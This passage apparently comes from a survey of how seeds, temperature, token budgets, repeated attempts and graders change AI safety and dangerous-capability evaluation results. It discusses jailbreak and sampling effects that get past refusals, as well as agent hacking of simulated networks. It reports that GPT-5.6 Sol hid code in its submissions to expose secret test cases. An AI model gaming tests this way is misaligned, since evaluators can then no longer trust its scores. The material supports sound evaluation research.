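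Other experiments have measured how much the overall results change between runs. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated tests of encoded harmful requests four to eight times per model under greedy decoding. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts flipped. The flips nearly canceled out, but the paper's main measure of harm still moved by 0.01 to 0.06. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran 100 adversarial prompts with five seeds on six models and found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points in the safety rate. The largest is close to the 5.0 points that 100 independent coin tosses would produce. The attack also introduced randomness through its search for a string of text to add to each prompt.

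A reader who reruns a large test with a new seed can therefore expect a refusal rate close to the published one. Flips matter much more for claims about individual prompts. Larsen found at least one compliant answer for 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total, although only about 6% of all answers complied. For those 454, an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a first compliant answer.

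### Whether a higher temperature raises the overall rate

Unlike a new seed, a new temperature can shift the true rate itself, and the experiments disagree about the direction.

In Larsen's study, the compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at the highest temperature. The label counts imply an average of about 6% over all temperatures, which would put the average for the three lower temperatures at about 7%. Larsen warns that the low rate may not mean safer behavior, since answers at high temperature can be too incoherent to help anyone.

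In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) drew up to 100 answers to each of about 90 prompts. Between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the failure rate stayed broadly stable for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from about 8% to 3%. However, Broadwater counted garbled answers as failures, and 6.1% of GPT-OSS 20B's answers at temperature 0 were garbled. Only 1.7% failed in any other way, so most of the improvement must come from fewer garbled answers. In a separate calibration test with Gemma alone, the failure rate rose slightly, from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0.

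Tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safety training, have found a more consistent rise with temperature. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. Attacks succeeded more often at higher temperatures against most models, but the size of the increase varied widely. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two reasoning models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to be safer with the paper's own method. Harmful answers increased with temperature, especially above 0.8 on a set of difficult jailbreaks called WildJailbreak. Raising top-p or top-k had a milder effect. These results may differ from Larsen's because a jailbreak brings the model closer to complying, so a flatter distribution more easily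 leads to a harmful answer. No study has tested this by running plain and adversarial versions of the same requests across temperatures and seeds.

Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing sampling settings could weaken the safeguards of open models. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), Howard, Su and colleagues studied the effect at much higher temperatures. They tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmless, using ten seeds. Of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, an average of 91.9% still produced a coherent refusal in a single sample at temperature 2.0. In ten samples, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, depending on the model and the test set.

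Howard and colleagues measured the missing 8.1% only on prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it is not a drop in the overall refusal rate. Those prompts can only lose refusals, and the measure leaves out the prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding, which can gain them. Some of the lost refusals were of harmless requests, which are better answered. In addition, few testers use a temperature of 2.0.

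The study helps explain how temperature weakens refusals. Under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91 of the harmful requests in one test set, and 87 of those refusals began with the same few words of apology. At temperature 2.0, 43% of the samples for the refused prompts diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of these did not begin with any known refusal phrase, although some may still have refused later in the response.

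### Repeated tests and retrained models

Fine-tuning, in which users train a model further, can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They tested the models on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and scored harmfulness as the share of requests a model fulfilled.

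When the team ran the test five times on each model at temperature 0.7, scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The team warns that a researcher's conclusion could depend on whether a model got "lucky" in a single run. For example, when asked for a hateful message about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticized the user in one run and wrote the message in another.

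Changing the fine-tuning seed had a larger effect. This seed controls randomness in training, so each value produces a slightly different model. Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of each model on each set of instructions and tested them after each of five passes through the data. In the most extreme case, Llama models after four passes through Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82. Random variation in the answers alone cannot easily explain this nine-point gap, because at scores near 0.78, one run over 440 prompts has a standard error of at most 2.0 points, and five such runs would typically span less than five points. However, this gap is the largest of 20 such comparisons, so it overstates the usual effect.

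Fine-tuned Llama models had higher average harmfulness scores at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in every case, but the ranges for the five training seeds overlapped considerably. A team that had trained only one Llama model could therefore have concluded that temperature made no difference, or even that raising it improved safety. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

These were small models that fulfilled most of the harmful requests after fine-tuning, so their scores could vary considerably. A model that refuses 98% of 440 prompts would have a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points per run.

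*Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives a similar comparison for Qwen3-8B. Results from two training seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in the rate of harmful answers and up to 8.0 points in the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests. Training seeds matter for the claim that a training method makes models safer, but less for a model report, which usually describes one finished model.

### Larger and closed models

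Larsen tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters and leaves open whether larger or closed models behave the same way. The 2026 evidence on this question is limited. In Howard and colleagues' tests, larger models were not always more stable. At temperature 2.0, Qwen3.8-27B, the largest model, kept only 84% of its greedy refusals on WildJailbreak, the lowest figure in the study, while Gemma 4 12B kept 95%.

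The broadest test of closed models is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which sampled five answers per prompt from 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, always at temperature 0.7. Its control set of 15 clearly harmful biological requests gave 75 answers per model. Seven models refused all 75 times, so their labels never changed between samples. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 72 times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only once, so their labels were also very stable.

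The perfect scores suggest that flips are rare when leading models receive obviously dangerous requests. However, each model's 75 refusals come from only 15 prompts, so the results are compatible with failures on up to 18% of similar prompts. The refusals by Anthropic's four models came from content filtering around the model, so they are little evidence of how consistent the model's own sampled answers would be. For a model with an intermediate score, such as Qwen3 Next 80B with 36 refusals out of 75, the total doesn't show whether the model consistently answered some prompts and refused others, or changed its answers on many of them.

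Weidener and colleagues also found that refusal rates varied much more with the wording of the system prompt than with the seed. On a subset of 36 prompts, changing that wording moved the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, but moved those of three models from other companies by 27 to 87 points. For some models, a report that gives the temperature but not the system prompt would leave out the more important setting.

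Older closed models have been tested more directly. Broadwater found that temperature had little effect on GPT-4o up to 0.8. Fraser and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini, which were safer on average than the original, apparently because OpenAI adds safeguards to its fine-tuning service, but their scores varied widely at both temperatures. None of these studies tests a leading 2026 model at several temperatures with several seeds at each, so Larsen's percentages should not be applied to such models in either direction.

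### The argument that safety evaluations lack robustness

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small test sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable graders often make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly. Their position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, not counting any uncertainty from sampling the answers.

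On sampling, Beyer and colleagues mainly criticize greedy decoding, which they describe as the dominant choice in this research. Chatbots usually sample their answers at random, so a greedy test measures behavior that users may never see. A model can refuse under greedy decoding and still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in normal use. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers under realistic settings and judging each one separately. They also want researchers to distinguish attacks that get one attempt from attacks that get many, partly because the grader's false alarms add up over many attempts.

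The paper includes counterarguments. Attacks on language models can require hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so larger tests would exclude many academic groups. Small tests can still reveal large effects. One team needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. Other areas of machine learning have also advanced quickly despite flawed measurements, such as the criticized metrics for image generation.

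These points are persuasive for research that looks for large effects, but less so for a model report that compares refusal rates of 98% and 99%, where the difference comes down to a few prompts. Cost is also a weaker objection to repeating a plain refusal test, because the test doesn't require searching for an attack. Fraser and colleagues accept that repetition is expensive, but ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model may be worth more than single runs of five models.

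Larsen's 98.7% agreement shows that one greedy answer predicts other greedy answers, but not how well it predicts what the same model will do at temperature 1.0. This may explain why Larsen, who finds a single greedy answer reliable and recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses, seems to disagree with Beyer and colleagues about greedy decoding. If a company deploys its model with greedy decoding, one answer per prompt may be enough to estimate the refusal rate on that set of prompts. If users get answers at temperature 1.0, the company needs to test at 1.0, and to draw several answers per prompt if it wants to know which prompts sometimes fail.

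## Experiments on dangerous-capability tests that vary the number of attempts

In most of the refusal experiments, changing the seed or temperature moved the overall rate by only a few points. Results on agent capability tests depend much more on how many attempts the agent gets and how much text it may process in each one. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised one of these limits twentyfold in its hacking tests, the length of tasks that the best models could reliably complete rose from about two hours of human work to 14.

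### Token budgets in hacking tests

Many of AISI's tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must get into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each attempt has a token budget, which covers everything the model reads and writes. Larger budgets used to help little, because agents lost track of their work and stopped making progress early. AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether this was still true of models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks went unsolved with a budget of 10 million tokens but were solved with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost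 less than $60.

AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI's hacking suite covered 71 tasks and ten models, with five attempts per task. With 71 tasks, 8% is five or six tasks. The success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even the largest budget gave only a lower bound on what these models could do.

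The effect looks larger when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a given chance of completing (80% in AISI's work). In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The 2-hour figure counts only successes that came within the first 2.5 million tokens. An agent that knew it had only that many tokens might have worked faster, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the difference.

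The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated in February 2026 that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a 4.7-month doubling trend became 60% steeper, horizons would double about every three months. The budget has this effect because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which holds back the newer models that could have solved them.

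More attempts can't always make up for a low token limit. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If each attempt is limited to 10 million tokens, its chance of success is close to zero, and the chance of at least one success stays close to zero even over many attempts.

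### Several submissions within one attempt

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five general-capability tests, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. Within an attempt, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. In both, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table shows averages across models and conditions.

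| Test | Tasks | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 0.3 | 14.2 |

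The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. The FrontierMath figure is also imprecise, because each of the 12 tasks counts for 8.3 percentage points.

The budget column starts from the budget that published evaluations typically use, which is already several million tokens for the two software tests. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25%. A larger budget can therefore make little or considerable difference to software tasks, depending on the starting budget.

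Repeated submission resembles the at-least-once rate, except that all the tries happen within a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it wasn't. Even the 9.3 points may be more than a real user would gain, because the user would have to pick the correct answer from those submitted. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

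The choice of score in a dangerous-capability evaluation depends partly on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, so it is reasonable to count a success on any attempt. Someone who asks for help with a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell the correct answer from nine wrong ones, so the score on a single answer is probably closer to the real benefit to that person.

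### One attempt or ten at a simulated network

A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the cyber ranges (simulated networks) that AISI was then using. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

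If AISI had made only one of those ten attempts on Cooling Tower, it would have had a 70% chance of reporting that the range remained unsolved. The chance would have been 29% with three of the ten attempts and 8% with five.

"Solved for the first time" is a milestone, not a threshold in anyone's safety policy. A hypothetical policy might require a developer to add safeguards once a model's success rate on Cooling Tower passes 50%. The mean rate is 30%, so the model would need no new safeguards. If the policy allowed three attempts, the rate would be 71% and the developer would have to add them. If the policy didn't state the number of attempts, whoever wrote up the result could decide whether safeguards were required.

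Ten attempts are also too few for some comparisons. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

The number of attempts matters less when results are extreme. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a harder range with stronger defenses. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's count as 12 out of 12. Any one of those runs would have led to the same verdict, although 12 successes are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. The main caveats have little to do with sampling. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head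 start.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent evaluator, measures time horizons mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. These mostly test general capability, though METR tends to prioritize them when they inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff first adjust the agent software on a small set of development tasks. They then run the agent six independent times on each task in a separate test set, for about 1,000 runs in total, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and for insufficient token budgets. METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the time a human expert needs for a task. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

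METR's data show how much its time horizons depend on averaging results across runs. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its mean success rate was about 50%. If METR had counted a task as solved after one success, the rate would have been about two thirds and the horizon longer. If it had required success in every run, the rate would have been about one third and the horizon shorter.

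More runs would do little to improve the precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Based on the same figures, differences between these tasks contribute at least 0.17 in the variance formula, while randomness within them contributes at most 0.08, which six runs reduce to about 0.014.

That uncertainty is large. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A safety threshold of one eight-hour working day would fall well inside this interval. The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, described in a March analysis (METR, 2026), which repeatedly resamples families of tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time. When METR later added long tasks, the upper limit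 for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times, according to its announcement of the new suite (METR, 2026). However, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times.

Critics have also focused on the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing conclusions about whole models, or about the arrival of very advanced AI, from 14 samples. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but received a horizon of only 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the fitted curve down.

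The tasks also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The growth rate of horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AISI's results suggest that the growth rate may not be as robust to changes in the token budget, which affected both the horizon and its growth rate in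 the hacking tests.

A model allowed several submissions can also use the early ones to learn about the test. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's intermediate submissions sometimes contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret test cases. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

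### Repeated runs in biology tests

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, assessed two versions of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. At a very high reasoning setting, it ran the later version at least ten times on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. The model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test.

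The ±0.3 can only describe reruns of the same questions. If each answer is scored simply right or wrong, ten runs on 322 questions give a standard error of about 2.7 points when the score is generalized to similar questions that SecureBio might have asked. The ±0.3 does imply that single runs differed by only about a point, so the model must have answered most questions consistently, either right almost every time or wrong almost every time. For this model and this test, one run would have given nearly the same score as ten.

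How refusals were scored mattered more. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Biology, a set of 96 difficult questions. GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 57.2%, but those scores exclude the questions each model refused to answer, about 16% of the set. Counting those refusals as wrong would lower the two scores to roughly 47% and 48%, below GPT-5.5's.

SecureBio's agent tests have many runs but few tasks. One covers nine steps of a protein-design workflow, with at least 20 runs per step for GPT-5.5 and ten for other models. Unequal numbers of runs are acceptable when comparing means, but they would favor GPT-5.5 if SecureBio compared how many steps each model completed at least once. On the planning step, every run included a statement of refusal, but the model often then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria. SecureBio would therefore find some ability on this step if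 it counted all runs, but would have no data if it excluded runs with a refusal.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with each task repeated five times. The same agent often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, improved only slightly.

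These are general-capability results. One of the benchmarks simulates customer service, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. McFadyen and colleagues report more positive evidence from hacking tasks, where newer models were more consistent than older ones on tasks they were able to solve. The two findings are compatible because McFadyen and colleagues measured only repeated success, and only on tasks that a model had solved in at least two of five attempts.

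The choice of that cutoff also affects the result. If a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, the task has a 47% chance of meeting a cutoff of two successes in five attempts, and an 83% chance if one success is enough.

The Princeton researchers point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One always fails on the same tasks, which its developer can identify and fix, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Unpredictable failure is the greater problem for a company that wants to use an agent, but it is less of an obstacle to misuse, because repeated attempts eventually get the unpredictable agent through nearly every task and never help the predictable one.

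### Temperature and reasoning effort

None of the experiments described so far varies temperature while holding attempts and budget fixed. In the best-known study of temperature and problem solving, Renze and Guven reported in 2024 that temperatures between 0 and 1 made no statistically significant difference to their models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. That study is now dated, because its models answered each question directly, whereas today's agents take hundreds of steps. The coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues are closer to current practice, but their tasks are harmless software repairs.

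On this evidence, temperature seems to matter much less than attempts or budget. Bjarnason and colleagues' agent went from 34% to 53% when it had five attempts instead of one, and the horizons AISI measured grew sevenfold with the budget. No comparable effect on problem solving has appeared for temperatures between 0 and 1. This conclusion is tentative because direct evidence from dangerous-capability tests is missing, and because temperature can matter more with many attempts, as Chen and colleagues found with early coding models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by AISI, lists temperature among the settings testers should adjust to get the strongest performance, which implies that AISI expected it to make some difference.

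SecureBio set reasoning effort very high, and McFadyen and colleagues fixed it at high or very high, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. They chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Neither team compared high effort with low effort on a dangerous task, so their results are probably a poor guide to what the same models would score at a provider's default setting.

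### Typical use or the most a determined user could obtain

Behind many of these choices is a disagreement about what a dangerous-capability evaluation should measure. In *Early lessons*, AISI aims for the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach, and acknowledges that its methods fall well short of it. This justifies large budgets, many attempts and the removal of safeguards. The cost figures support it, since an attempt that costs $10 to $60 is affordable for almost any serious attacker. AISI's researchers also warn that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. (These numbers are an illustration and not a measurement.)

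The argument for measuring typical performance is that much of the risk may come from people with little skill, money or patience. McFadyen and colleagues also say that results at high budgets show what well-resourced groups could do, while results at low budgets show how accessible the capability is to everyone else. AISI recommends that tests concerned with inexperienced users imitate those users' prompts. Trying to measure maximum performance can also inflate scores if testers tune the agent on the tasks they later use to score it. AISI and METR keep separate tasks for tuning.

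SecureBio commits in its published principles to testing models as close as possible to the form users will get, and also to asking developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. Testing both seems right because the results measure different things, but it doubles the work and depends on the developer's cooperation.

Irregular proposes a partial compromise, cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run on Cooling Tower cost $50 (an invented price), three successes in ten attempts would mean about $167 per success. A reader could then judge who would pay that much without first deciding how persistent an attacker is.

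However, both this measure and the at-least-once rate assume that a failed attempt only uses up computing time. In AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, no security team was watching the network. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and end the attack, so the success rate on the first attempt would be more relevant, even for a determined, well-funded attacker.

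## Randomness from serving systems, hidden defaults and graders

A tester can set the temperature to 0, fix the seed, publish both and still get different results on a rerun. The server's arithmetic can change with the number of other users, the grading model may sample at random, and a provider may ignore or change a setting. In the measurements researchers have made, the choice of grader has the largest effect and the server's arithmetic has the smallest.

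### How other users' requests change an answer

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,234 rounds to 1,230 both times, and the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real models keep more digits, but each token's score depends on a very large number of such sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a list of eight numbers that gave 102 different totals depending on the order in which they were added.

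"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" argues that the programs that produce a language model's answers almost never let the order of a sum depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. It therefore considers it mostly wrong to blame changing answers on the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish, a common explanation. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

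Servers save time by processing requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the software adds numbers. When the batch is large, the software can give each core whole sums to compute. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end. The split changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which someone testing a hosted model can neither see nor control.

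The rounding error usually has no effect, because the most probable token leads by much more than the error. But when two tokens nearly tie, it can change which one ranks first. If "Sorry" has a score of 2.0001 and "Sure" has 2.0000, an error of 0.0002 can reverse them. Greedy decoding then takes the other token, and the rest of the answer may differ too. A fixed seed doesn't prevent such changes at higher temperatures, because a tiny shift in the probabilities can still change the choice when the random draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens.

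Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

The remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, and batch-invariant ones add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model that normally produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version of the kernels and 42 after one improvement. Testers running a safety test on their own machines can tolerate that slowdown, but a company that serves millions of users has less reason to accept it.

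### How often batching changes a safety label

Answers with different text often get the same label. In Larsen's refusal experiment, the five greedy answers matched character for character on 73.4% of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But the labels changed on 5.1% of prompts for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen, and the grader caused some of those changes.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, isolates the effect of batching. The first of its four studies ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with greedy decoding and compared the labels their outputs received under different batch conditions. Labels changed on 0.51% of safety items, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks, and on 0.14% of capability items, such as science questions. The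 capability items served as a control, because both kinds of label should change about equally often if batching simply disturbs text at random.

Most of the apparent safety changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 candidate changes and found that the model's behavior had changed in only 17. In the others, the automatic scorer had made a mistake, such as missing a refusal that was worded differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, which would be one or two prompts in Larsen's set of 876. That is close to the 0.14% for capability items, so the apparent fragility of refusals may have come mostly from the scorer. One person did the review, and nobody checked it.

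A larger study of 15 models found that safety labels did not generally change more often than capability labels (the ratio was 0.94). Between zero and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. These figures come from automatic scoring without a manual check, so the true rates are probably lower. The best predictor of how often a model's labels changed was how often its text changed, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a rule-based scorer always gives identical text the same label.

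Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the answers. The test found no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were toward unsafe answers, but server records confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

The clearest evidence about the cause comes from 55 items whose labels had changed in the first study. Kadadekar reran them on one type of GPU with vLLM, a widely used serving program. With the standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed again, but no labels or texts changed with batch-invariant kernels. Kadadekar chose these items because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 doesn't estimate how often labels flip in general. But the comparison is good evidence that the order of addition caused those 22 changes, at least for three small models on this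 equipment.

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting users will get. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, had much larger effects in related studies on the same equipment, so Kadadekar would check that first. Numerical precision is therefore probably more important to report than batch size.

### Graders that label the same answer differently

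A language model used as a grader has its own sampling settings. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) audited aisev, an open-source safety-testing harness from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The harness called its grader without setting a temperature or seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, disagreement on single items reached about 50%, the rate expected from coin tosses. This happened on items near the line between pass and fail, so it is weak evidence about the average item.

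Tamba then made 690 calls to graders from two providers, across three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips, but one or two of seven borderline items still flipped with top-k set to 1, which leaves the grader only its most probable token. Batch effects are a plausible cause, since graders also run on shared servers. The share of items that flip would be much lower in a complete test, because all seven of these were borderline.

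*The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study, reports a similar pattern outside safety testing. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate as a grader from 13.3% to 2.8%. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and seven of 29 questions still got inconsistent verdicts.

Larsen's data show grader noise in an actual refusal test. When a model gives the same answer five times, any difference between the labels must come from the grader. Larsen's grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at the default temperature of 1.0 because Larsen set none. With the tested models at temperature 0, it gave mixed labels on one of the 643 prompts where Llama's answers were identical, and on nine of the 154 where Qwen 2.5's were. The grader therefore caused at least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. Over all temperatures, it gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama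 answers and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. Identical answers are probably often short, standard refusals, which are easy to label, so noise on the remaining answers could be higher.

Noise of this size has little effect on an overall refusal rate. If 3.61% of pairs disagree, the grader adds a standard error of at most 0.45 percentage points to a run of 876 prompts.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, reports a more extreme case. Its grader, Kimi K3 at temperature 0, judged the same file of 100 answers four times and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. The verdict on 18 items changed within the last three passes. If verdicts varied independently at that rate, the highest and lowest of four totals would differ by about five on average, not 11. Something else probably differed between the passes, perhaps the order of the answers, since the grader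 saw several models' answers to each prompt together in shuffled order. On 21 long items, Kimi K3 reached its token limit while still reasoning and gave no verdict, so the team had to grade them again with a limit three times as high.

### Consistent graders that disagree with each other

Repeated grading averages out noise but not consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of model graders on school essays, found that the choice of temperature 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the grader. Temperature shifted the graders' average severity by no more than 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

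Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the same 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the two graders agreed on 89.1%. Most of the disagreements ran in one direction, with Llama 3.1 70B counting 5.6% of the answers as compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku counting 8.3%. For Llama 3.1 8B alone, the refusal rate was 83.1% when graded by Llama 3.1 70B and 79.3% when graded by Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reader who knew every sampling setting but not the grader could therefore misjudge the refusal rate by almost four points, several times the typical change from a new seed.

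The gap can be far larger for agents. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a model grader with the built-in scoring program of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the grader read the same 2,160 episodes twice, it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the program on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the program failed. By these counts, the agents succeeded in 53% of episodes according to the program and 96% according to the grader. A grader can therefore be highly repeatable and still produce a very different score from another grader, though the comparison alone doesn't establish which score is closer to the truth.

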